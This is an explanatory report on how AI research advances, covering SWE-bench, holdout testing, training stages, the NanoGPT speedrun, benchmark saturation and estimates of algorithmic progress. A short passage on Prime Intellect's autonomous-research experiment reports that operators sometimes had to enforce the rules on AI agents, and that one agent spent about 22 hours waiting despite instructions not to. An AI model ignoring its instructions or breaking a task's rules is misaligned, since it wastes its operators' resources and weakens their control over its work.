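# How AI research progress arises from models, datasets, tasks and environments

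## What models, datasets, tasks and environments are

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programmers write a procedure that adjusts a program, example after example, until it behaves as they want. The programmers don't write the program's rules themselves. Researchers in the field mostly try to get better programs out of this process by designing new kinds of models, changing how models learn, collecting new examples, posing new problems or building new settings for practice. Most of these attempts bring little or no improvement, and a few bring a large one. Researchers usually report the result as a score on a standard test. These tests often measure less than their names suggest, so understanding how AI improves requires knowing what they measure as well as what goes into a system.

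### A system that fixes bugs

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* to test whether language models, programs that produce text (including code) one fragment at a time, can repair faulty software. The problems come from GitHub, a website that hosts much of the world's open-source code. Users there report a fault by filing an "issue", and a programmer who has a fix offers it as a "pull request", a bundle of edits that the project's maintainers may merge into the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in the programming language Python. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 problems.

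Each of these is a **task**, a defined problem with a way to measure how well a system solved it. The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the code as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to produce the edits; the human fix changed about 33 lines on average. A **grader**, which can be a person, a model or a program, determines whether the attempt succeeded. Here it is a program that applies the edits and runs the project's tests, including tests of whether existing features still work. The **metric** summarizes the results in one number, here the percentage of issues resolved.

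A fixed set of tasks with a metric becomes a **benchmark** when researchers use it to compare models. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes a benchmark as a shared framework that a community has adopted, and Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) build on that definition in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, include the public leaderboard as a component of a benchmark, along with the problem, the data and the metric.

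A **model** is a trained system together with its design, or architecture. It turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions that use numbers called parameters. The architecture determines how the parameters are combined, and the **training method** sets their values. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a model of the same name that has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them on any given fragment of text.

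A model's test score can also depend heavily on its **harness**, the software that supplies instructions, tools and memory and sets the number of attempts. In 2023 the best model on SWE-bench was Anthropic's Claude 2. It resolved 1.96% of the issues when a keyword search chose which files to show it, and 4.8% when the harness gave it exactly the files that the human programmer had changed.

Both figures are now out of date. According to *AI in 2025*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, a coding agent named Devin solved about 14% of SWE-bench tasks in March 2024, and by November 2025 two models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, had each reached 74%. These scores are not strictly comparable, because harnesses have changed since 2023 and the benchmark now exists in several versions. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the area, lists a version with more reliable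 tasks, versions in other programming languages, and newer benchmarks with longer and harder problems. Still, a change of version could not plausibly account for most of the rise from 2% to 74%.

A **dataset** is a collection of examples that researchers use to train or test a model. Jimenez and colleagues also released one for training, with 19,000 issues and their fixes, so a model trained on it is shown the answers. An **environment** lets a model look for the answer itself in a live copy of the project, where it opens files, makes an edit, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, and a grader marks the outcome. The same raw material can be used for training or testing. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) offers 1,632 GitHub issues in seven programming languages as a benchmark, and also provides 4,723 instances to start a collection for training.

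**Compute** is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, often counted in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the compute needed to produce a model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used 1,024 specialised chips for about 56 days to produce a model with 32 billion parameters, which comes to $2.75 million at two dollars per chip-hour. Models tend to improve fairly predictably as their size, data and compute increase. A new method therefore has to achieve more than the same money would without it. Researchers sometimes measure this improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the method reduces the compute needed for a given performance.

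### Keeping the test apart

A model with billions of parameters can simply store many of the answers it has seen. Researchers therefore split their data. The model learns from the training set, and they score it on a test set that they have held out. The reasoning behind this holdout method is statistical. For a model $f$ and $n$ held-out examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$, the measured error is

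$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. In bug fixing one can let $\ell$ be 0 if the tests pass and 1 if they do not, and then $1-\hat{R}(f)$ is the share of issues resolved. What people want to know is the expected error, $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, the average over all the problems that might have come from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out three conditions which together license the step from the measured error to the expected one: the test data are independent of the model, the examples are independent draws from one and the same distribution, and there are enough of them. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice, at the price of wider error margins.

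Size is the easiest property to check. If a model resolves half the issues, the standard error is about one percentage point on 2,294 independent tasks, but nearly three on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a reduced version for cheaper testing. A two-point lead on SWE-bench Lite is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The requirement that data come from a single distribution is easy to break. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits, came from government data in which US Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and high-school students the test digits. The makers of MNIST shuffled the two groups together before splitting them into new training and test sets. SWE-bench has a similar limit. Its issues come from 12 Python projects, so the statistics by themselves support conclusions about similar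 issues but not about, say, a bank's code.

Jimenez and colleagues kept their training data independent of the benchmark by taking the 19,000 examples from 37 projects that do not appear in it. This protects the test against models trained on their data, but not against a model that somebody else has trained on a large part of the internet, including GitHub. As *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out, whoever evaluates such a model neither knows nor controls what data it was trained on.

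### The stages of training

A language model starts as an architecture with random parameters. In **pretraining**, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then on much smaller amounts of selected material and long documents. NVIDIA's model trained on 20 trillion tokens, and the company added 173 billion tokens of fresh code from GitHub for this model. Pretraining produces a base model, which is generally not yet suited to practical use, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). For example, a base model given a bug report may well continue with another bug report instead of a fix, even though its training text included many fixes.

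**Post-training** turns this into a system that does what people ask. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. In early experiments on SWE-bench, CodeLlama, an open model for code, tended to return placeholders or unrelated code when Jimenez and colleagues asked it for edits to a whole project, so they trained it on issues paired with the human fix. The larger version then wrote edits that the software could apply in 54% of cases, compared with 43% for Claude 2, but it resolved only 0.7% of the issues, while Claude 2 resolved about 2%. It had learned the format of a fix far better than how to solve the problem, which fits the description of fine-tuning in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, as the stage that teaches a model to give answers in the right shape. More recent recipes train the model to imitate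 the steps leading to the final edit as well as the edit itself. NVIDIA had other models attempt real GitHub issues, recorded every step, and removed recordings in which the model cycled between edits and tests without making progress or kept reading without changing anything.

In **reinforcement learning**, the model makes its own attempts, a grader marks them, and the training method adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, finds that generating attempts takes most of the time and electricity, and updating the model takes the rest. The Olmo team also discarded problems that the model already solved too often, since it had little left to learn from them. Problems that are far too hard are no more useful, because the grader has nothing to reward if earlier training has left the model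 unable to find a correct fix even occasionally. *What Broke & Why* calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" because it cannot strengthen an attempt that the model never makes.

When no program can check a model's answers, human preferences can provide the training signal instead. In the usual method, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare several of the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained using those predictions as the reward. Training a model to fix bugs often doesn't require this stage, because tests can check the fixes.

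The stages differ greatly in cost. Of Olmo 3's 56 days, pretraining and its extensions took about 47, and all of post-training about nine.

### An account of the field from 2022

According to a 2022 account of how machine learning advances, measurement comes first. Researchers turn a vague goal, such as "write good software", into a problem with a numerical score, such as "make these tests pass". The score lets them compare quite different approaches and detect improvements too small to see by eye. In this account, automatic grading is preferable to human judgement, which is slow, expensive and noisy, and theory is likely to offer little practical guidance.

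It then observes that most work goes into small problems that resemble larger ones. The standard example is ImageNet, a benchmark in which a program sorts photographs into a thousand categories, more than a hundred of them dog breeds. The researchers who competed on it mostly wanted techniques for learning from images, or for learning in general, rather than a way to identify dogs. Freiesleben and Zezulka name two such techniques, dropout and batch normalization, that became standard because they raised ImageNet scores. Model builders often tried a design first on CIFAR-10, a smaller problem with tiny pictures in ten classes, and moved to ImageNet if the design looked promising. The account concedes that a small problem may leave out whatever made the large one hard.

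Its last observation is that few papers advance a field significantly. It estimates that a paper making real progress on a given problem appears once every six months to three years. As evidence, it reports that among 2016 papers at a dozen leading conferences, the top 1% received 52.7% of the citations and the bottom half received 2.8%. Citations are better evidence of attention than of contribution, because when a later paper absorbs a small improvement, readers tend to cite the later paper.

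The account also predicted an upheaval in reinforcement learning, which at the time needed laborious tuning and had not yet benefited from large pretrained models. The prediction has held up well. In the same year, OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to a pretrained language model to make InstructGPT, and people preferred its answers to those of much larger base models. By 2025 and 2026, reinforcement learning against automatic graders was a regular stage in training models such as Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. But much of the change came from outside reinforcement learning, since pretraining supplied a model whose attempts were worth grading. The first success also relied on human judgement, which the account had distrusted as a measure.

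### What a reported advance can claim

Suppose a paper presents a new training method, and the resulting system resolves 60% of the issues in a benchmark where the best earlier system resolved 55%. A reader might conclude that the score has gone up, that the method is better than its predecessors, or that the system is more capable and would fix more bugs in code outside any benchmark. These are different claims, and the rest of this report is about when one supports the next.

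The claim of a **higher score** needs the least support. If the holdout conditions are met, the score is evidence that the system would also do better on further issues of the same kind under the same harness, but it doesn't show why the system did better.

To show a **better method**, researchers need to compare it with a baseline, the existing method they hope to beat, while keeping everything else the same. Otherwise the gain may be due to more compute, newer data or a more generous harness. The same goes for a new dataset. When NVIDIA's researchers added a group of legal datasets to the late training of a smaller model, its average on LegalBench, a benchmark of legal questions, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. An experiment of this design gives good grounds for crediting the data, but much weaker grounds for thinking that the model became better at legal work, because some of the new material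 closely resembled the test, including a dataset with "LegalBench" in its name.

A company can build a **more capable system** without a better method, by training an old design with ten times the compute. But a higher benchmark score supports the claim that a system is more capable only if the benchmark represents more than its own test items. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide this requirement into two steps. The result must carry over to other benchmarks of the same activity, which experiments can check, and the benchmark must capture the activity itself, which takes argument. For example, passing tests is a large part of fixing a bug, but maintainers also care whether they can read the new code. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, hold that a score is evidence of capability only given a theory of what being capable at the task means, and that evaluators mostly leave this theory unstated.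 *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) similarly argues that a score of 82% does not show that a system has 82% of the intended capability. In a benchmark such as SWE-bench, the grader applies a fixed rule, but it remains an open question whether that rule captures what the designers meant to measure.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that evidence for each of two inferences may not support making them in sequence, because they may concern different things. For example, one study tests a bare model on GitHub issues, and another finds that a company's engineers ship fewer faults when they review the edits of a product built on that model. Both results can be right without the first supporting the second, which depends on the product, the reviewers and the company's own code. Reynolds also gives a case from law in which the missing step did harm. Vendors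 advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) based on how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

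## How a shared task with a score accumulates small improvements

SWE-bench is an example of the **common task method**, a way of organising research that is much older than language models. Many groups work on the same problem and report results that anyone can compare. First, somebody publishes the data that define the problem. The groups then agree on a metric, which a neutral party often computes. Anyone may compete, using any method the rules allow. Finally, the competitors study the winning method and build their next attempts on it. This last step lets small improvements accumulate, because a 1% improvement to the leading method becomes part of what the next competitor improves by another 1%.

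### Origins in speech and language research

The method grew out of funders' loss of trust in research on machine translation and speech recognition. John Pierce of Bell Labs chaired a committee whose 1966 report led US agencies to cut their support for machine translation. Three years later he attacked speech recognition, comparing its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In the mid-1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, wanted to fund such work again, but not demonstrations that impressed visitors without teaching anyone anything. Charles Wayne, a programme manager there, had every funded team work on the same data, and a government standards institute scored their systems on recordings the teams had not seen.

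The linguist Mark Liberman wrote in a 2010 obituary of the speech researcher Fred Jelinek that, in his experience, error rates on shared tasks fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, then level off at a point that depends on the task and the quality of the data. He found that most of the fall comes from many small improvements. The statistician David Donoho took up Liberman's account in *50 Years of Data Science* (2015) and credited shared tasks with much of machine learning's practical success. Both men were generalising from fields where the method had worked, so their accounts are more useful for understanding how it works than for showing that it always does.

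### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a recent common task with a public record of almost every step. In May 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy published code that reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 124 million parameters. Training took 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. Keller Jordan turned this into a race to train a language model to the same quality on the same hardware in less time.

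"The same quality" means a validation loss of at most 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text held out from training:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and $N$ is 10,485,760 tokens. Since $e^{3.28}$ is about 27, a model at the target is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens.

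Under the rules that Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* records from early 2025, competitors may not alter the stream of training or validation text or use certain slow compiler settings, but they may do nearly anything else. They must also submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that their average loss is at or below 3.28. Two runs of identical code end at slightly different losses, so a competitor could otherwise repeat a slightly inferior recipe until one run happened to reach the target.

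A few of the steps, taken from that history and from the longer list in Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, show how varied the changes were:

| Time before | Time after | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 min | 31.4 min | Better learning rate; a newer way of encoding the order of tokens |
| 31.4 min | 24.9 min | The Muon optimizer |
| 13.1 min | 12.0 min | A newer version of PyTorch, the software library |
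| 7.2 min | 5.03 min | A newly released library for attention, the operation by which tokens draw on earlier ones |
| 204 s | 188.5 s | 8-bit arithmetic in the output layer, with two smaller changes |
| 163.9 s | 163 s | One layer removed |
| 104.9 s | 99.3 s | A lookup table for pairs of neighbouring tokens |
| 79.2 s | 76.26 s | More flexible connections between layers and within attention |

If the $i$-th record cuts the time by a fraction $r_i$, the time after $n$ records is $T_n=T_0\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-r_i)$. Many tiny cuts can together reduce the time greatly. In Brunborg's list, 74 records took the time from 214 seconds at the start of January 2025 to 67.6 seconds in 2026, with an average cut of about 1.6%. Half of them cut the time by 1% or less. Few such changes would justify a paper on their own, and many would be undetectable in a single comparison.

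METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. By the end of that period, 36 contributors had cut the record time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. Shallow and moderate changes, such as upgrading a library or adapting a known technique, account for a factor of about 21, and deeper ideas for the remaining factor of about 1.5. METR also grouped the changes by origin. Ideas imported directly from papers or libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6. A researcher made these judgements with help from an AI coding tool, and another judge might classify the records differently. This method can also understate the contribution of deep ideas, since later shallow records often refine them.

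Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, whereas a third of the later ones did. Competitors first imported techniques from published research, then invented more of their own once those ran out. Between the two phases the race seemed to be over. The record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Much of that fall came from one newcomer whom a closed laboratory would have been unlikely to find, since this person did not work in AI and had been studying language models in their spare time for six months.

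Most of the gain in speed seems to come from needing fewer operations rather than from using the chips better. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* uses AI tools to estimate how much arithmetic the record runs needed, and finds that it fell roughly in step with the time. The number of training tokens also fell, from 10 billion in Karpathy's run to 0.73 billion in the record run by early 2025.

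### One small record from the inside

The list of records leaves out the failed attempts. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three Yale students cut the time from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds for a course project. They tried about two dozen ideas, and about a third failed on the first run. They ran each of the others eight times because the existing recipe's loss varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.0014, and averaging over $n$ runs reduces this by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$.

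The idea that worked concerns attention. Each token collects information from the text so far, including from itself, and the model adds the result to what it already holds about that token. The part that came from the token itself is therefore largely redundant. If $y$ is the output of attention and $\hat v$ is the direction of the token's own contribution, one can subtract that part:

$$y\leftarrow y-\tanh(\alpha)\,\langle y,\hat v\rangle\,\hat v$$

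A published method removes all of it, which is equivalent to replacing $\tanh(\alpha)$ with 1. In the students' first trial, this left the loss just above 3.28. They then made $\alpha$ a learned parameter, separate for each attention unit and starting from zero. The learned values ranged from about 0.08 to 0.96 in one run. Applying this change to more layers lowered the loss enough that they could shorten training from 1,440 steps to 1,410. At 1,410 steps, the old recipe failed with a mean loss of 3.2832, while the new one passed with 3.2787, a difference of about three times the run-to-run variation. The shorter training saved a little over half a second.

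Several of the failures reflect how the task was set up. Some newer optimizers keep long running averages that need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, so they could not help in a run of 1,440 steps, although they might in a longer one. The students also noticed that a replacement for an existing component has to outperform something experts have tuned for months, while an addition only has to improve the current model. A mature shared task therefore favours additions, whether or not they are the best way to build a model from scratch.

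### Muon, from the speedrun to large models

The October 2024 record introduced Muon, a new optimizer. An optimizer is the rule that converts each batch of examples into a change in the parameters. Training computes a gradient, the direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss. Adam, the usual optimizer, scales the step for each parameter separately. Muon instead treats a layer's parameters as a matrix. It takes a running average $G=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ of recent gradients, where $\Sigma$ holds the strength of the proposed change along a set of perpendicular directions. Usually a few directions are far stronger than the rest. Muon uses approximately $UV^{\top}$ as the update, which gives every direction about the same strength, so that the weak ones also get learned.

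Computing this decomposition exactly at every step would be too slow. Muon scales $G$ down to a starting matrix $X$ and repeats the following five times:

$$X\leftarrow aX+b\,(XX^{\top})X+c\,(XX^{\top})^2X$$

Each step changes a strength $\sigma$ to $a\sigma+b\sigma^3+c\sigma^5$, where $a=3.4445$, $b=-4.7750$ and $c=2.0315$. A strength of 0.1 rises to 0.34 and then 0.99, after which it varies between roughly 0.7 and 1.1 without settling at 1. Jordan's group chose the constants to raise small values as fast as possible, after finding by experiment that the remaining variation hardly mattered.

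The history that Ecosyste.ms preserves traces Muon to a theoretical proposal and an earlier race on CIFAR-10, the small image benchmark. Two theorists, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, had proposed this kind of iteration as an efficient way to compute an older optimizer, and Bernstein sent the group a draft. The details came from the CIFAR-10 race, and the NanoGPT speedrun then showed that the method worked on language. Theory supplied the central step and experiment settled the rest, although the 2022 account of the field predicted that theory would offer little practical guidance.

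Jordan did not write a conventional paper about Muon, because he doubted that good-looking results in a paper show whether an optimizer works. Larger laboratories adopted it anyway. METR's examples are two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5. Moonshot first had to add weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at each step, because some parameters kept growing in long runs. In the speedrun, ordinary weight decay had done more harm than good. With this change, Muon worked in a model several thousand times larger than the speedrun's, though that doesn't show how large its advantage is over well-tuned rivals.

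Jordan accepts that some speedrun techniques probably won't scale. In October 2024 the group applied its full recipe at the time to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which matched the GPT-2 model of the same size on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233 of compute instead of $576, making it 2.5 times cheaper. The same recipe was about three and a half times faster than its baseline at the original, smaller size, so some of the gain seems to have been lost at the larger size, although the two comparisons measure quality differently.

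### When the steps stopped being small

In 2026 the pattern of 1% improvements ended. One record cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds by combining half a dozen changes, including a table with 84.6 million rows for short sequences of tokens. In October Herman Brunborg reported a time of 6.7 seconds, a larger proportional cut than all the records since January 2025 combined.

Brunborg's method exploits repetition in text. While the H100s train the model, the computer's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, build a table from 37 billion tokens of text showing which token usually follows a given sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The validation text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that occur only one to five times in those 37 billion tokens. On such passages, a model without hints has a loss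 between 3.4 and 4.6, compared with between 0.03 and 0.19 for the model with hints. Most of the total gain, however, comes from more ordinary material, such as stock phrases.

Whether this is progress in training language models depends on what people wanted from the task. The system assigns probabilities to text, as the definition requires, and large laboratories also research lookup tables. But a competitor who wanted a small network that had learned as much as GPT-2 now has a small network that relies on a very large lookup table. The rules didn't distinguish between the two because the question hadn't come up in two years.

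### AI agents join the race

A task with a clear score, a short run and a public history also suits an AI agent, a language model with tools that works through many steps without supervision. By April 2026, agents had shared credit with humans for four speedrun records. One of these agents, Station, found that compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR judged all four contributions shallow or moderate, but much like a random sample of recent human ones. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that an automated system cut the time further, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

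Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) ran the loop at a larger scale. It used a variant of the race in which the model and data are fixed, competitors may change only the optimizer and its settings, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target. Two agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5), carried out about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 chip-hours. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

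The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods. They borrowed heavily, and both could read the proposals that human competitors had posted. Claude found one important ingredient only because it happened to fetch the latest proposals after its operators restarted it. In a separate phase, when the company allowed only ideas that passed a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. The experiment was also not fully autonomous, since people stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the work but sometimes to enforce the rules or move an agent off a dead end. Claude spent about 22 hours of its first session waiting for instructions, although it had been told not to wait.

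Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a stricter follow-up with 18 models, 153 runs and no internet access. Each agent had eight H200 chips for up to about nine days. To claim a record, it had to train its recipe on eight fixed random seeds and achieve a mean loss below 3.27859, a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, which people claimed to have cut to 2,600. According to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best run, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 reached 2,920 and GPT-5.5 reached 3,234.

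Most of the models had similar ideas but ran experiments differently. Weaker models discarded a whole family of methods after one bad run, or took a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Stronger models repeated borderline results, removed components that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. Many agents also noticed that the estimate of random variation given in their instructions was too high, and measured the variation themselves.

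The ranking is less certain than the final results make it appear. Prime Intellect usually ran at least three attempts per model and continued the promising ones, so the best results also had the most time. Fable 5 had 8.7 days and GPT-5.5 had 1.1. Fable 5 already led after the first 24 hours, at 3,010 steps to GPT-5.5's 3,234, but the gap was less than half its final size. Newer models may also have read more of the speedrun's history in training, and cutting off the internet does not remove that knowledge. The company found no fundamentally new method in any run.

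In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR used its access to internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is stronger evidence than any speedrun because it concerns the development of leading models. But outsiders cannot check it well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate is also for well-specified tasks, on which agents can repeatedly try changes and score the results. Work with unclear goals may not have sped up nearly as much.

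### From launch to saturation

Most benchmarks, unlike the speedrun, have a maximum score of 100%. When a hard benchmark is first released, all models fail nearly every problem, so researchers learn little about which model is better. As methods improve, the scores spread out and the benchmark becomes more informative. Eventually the best models all score close to 100% and researchers can no longer use the benchmark to distinguish them, which is called **saturation**. For example, on a test of 50 problems, scores of 96% and 98% differ by one problem.

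A benchmark's useful life can now be very short. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. In the paper that shares its name, Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, verified a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, eight months after it had launched a successor to the benchmark.

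By contrast, ImageNet supported improvements for nearly a decade, as Moritz Hardt recalls in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. A benchmark that lasts 14 months gives competitors less time to learn from each other's wins, which is the fourth step of the method. Companies raised scores on Tier 4 by making general models stronger, using methods they mostly did not publish. The benchmark therefore mainly measured progress, whereas the speedrun also let outsiders contribute 1% improvements.

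### What makes a task useful to research

The speedrun suggests that many people can improve on a task together only if each run is cheap and the score is objective and steady enough to show small gains. At two dollars per chip-hour, the price used in the accounts for Olmo 3, three minutes on eight chips cost 80 cents, so even a student can afford dozens of failures. The number of runs needed to tell an improvement of size $\delta$ from random variation with standard deviation $\sigma$ grows as $(\sigma/\delta)^2$, so if the noise is halved, a given gain can be detected with a quarter of the runs.

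The task should also be hard but solvable. Tier 4, with a score of 5%, gave a small team almost no way to make incremental progress, whereas the speedrun began with working code that anyone could make slightly faster. Finally, the task should resemble something people want. Whether the speedrun does is more debatable, because it covers only pretraining and uses a model thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from such a race would be used in real training, and values it mainly for its fast feedback. Muon is the best evidence that some of these methods are used. Tasks that resemble real training more closely tend to need more compute, a tradeoff the 2022 account of the field acknowledged.

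### Whether shared tasks narrow research

The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson make the most developed case against the method in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), which draws on interviews and computational analysis of the field's history. They agree with Liberman and Donoho that benchmarking gave researchers clear roles, let newcomers contribute quickly and showed sponsors what they were getting. But they argue that it also tied the field to the interests of its military and commercial patrons, and to a single kind of success, predictive accuracy, which left researchers who explored something else with no score to report. They see the result as a monoculture of ever-larger neural networks with long-neglected problems in explainability, social harm and energy use.

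The speedrun supports part of this. The Yale students had no way to credit an optimizer that starts slowly. Because the speedrun's recipe is already highly tuned, any replacement that would need months of its own tuning is at a disadvantage. Making a model easier to understand also doesn't improve its score.

The objection is weaker as a claim about methods, since this kind of competition can produce inventive methods even while its goal stays rigid. Muon displaced Adam, one of the field's most entrenched defaults, because a newcomer with a better time did not need to persuade anybody. The share of invented ideas rose as the race went on, and the two largest cuts in time in 2026 relied on tables that earlier competitors had mostly ignored. When the original race proved too short for some optimizers, its organisers added other tracks, including one for a larger model.

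Koch and Peterson also object to the field's goals, and a single race cannot settle that objection because it concerns everything the field has chosen not to score. Hardt concedes most of the critics' charges but defends benchmarks on their record, arguing that the method worked even though nobody at the time understood why. No field of similar size and funding did without shared scores, so a direct comparison is impossible. The closest is with AI research before the late 1980s, which had more varied aims and lost much of its funding because researchers could not show progress.

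## How much new models and training methods contribute

The speedrun compares methods at one small size and one target loss. Laboratories train their leading models with many millions of times more compute, and a method's advantage may grow or shrink at that scale. Researchers therefore measure how much compute a new method saves and whether the saving changes as training runs get larger.

### Compute-equivalent gain

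Suppose an old method reaches a certain loss with compute $C$, and a new method reaches the same loss with $C/f(C)$. Then $f(C)$ is the **compute-equivalent gain** of the new method at $C$. If a new optimizer cuts the compute needed from $10^{20}$ FLOPs to $5\times10^{19}$, the gain is 2. A "method" here means everything about training except the compute, including the architecture and the choice between a bigger model and more data.

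Many studies quote a single number, as if $f$ were constant. Whether it is constant depends on how each method's loss falls as compute grows. For many language models the loss roughly follows a power law:

$$L(C)=E+a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. Researchers find $a$ and $\alpha$ by training models of several sizes. If the old method has the values $a_0,\alpha_0$ and the new one $a_1,\alpha_1$, then setting the two losses equal gives

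$$f(C)=\left(\frac{a_0}{a_1}\right)^{1/\alpha_1}C^{\,1-\alpha_0/\alpha_1}$$

When the exponents are equal, $C$ cancels and the new method saves the same factor at every scale. When the new method has the larger exponent, its gain is **scale-dependent** and grows by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute.

### Estimates from published models

The early estimates mostly ignored this dependence. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the best ImageNet model of 2012. The amount fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same years.

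The 44-fold gain depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. It was trained for 90 passes through the data but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62, and Hernandez and Brown note that stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Estimates of progress depend even more on the accuracy chosen as the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. Few people would take 0.67 months as a real rate of invention, because old designs need enormous compute to reach a high accuracy, if they can reach it at all, so any model that does reach it appears to save a huge amount.

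For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two old collections of text. They fitted a formula in which the loss falls with the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$, and in which better methods make both count for more each year:

$$L=\frac{A}{\left(N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}\right)^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{\left(D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

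$Y$ is the year of publication, and $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ are the yearly rates of improvement. Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss because their data were too noisy to estimate it. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, a figure that later papers often quote. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation. No pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and they warned that some methods help only at large scale while others stop helping there. They also found that better methods contributed less than scaling, which they credited with 60 to 95% of the improvement. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period.

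Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the formula treats all laboratories as having equally good methods in any one year. Some have better methods than others, and they may choose how much data to use accordingly. If the best laboratories use less data because they need less, data will look less useful in the published record than it is, and the formula will attribute more of the fall in loss to the passage of time, which it counts as better methods.

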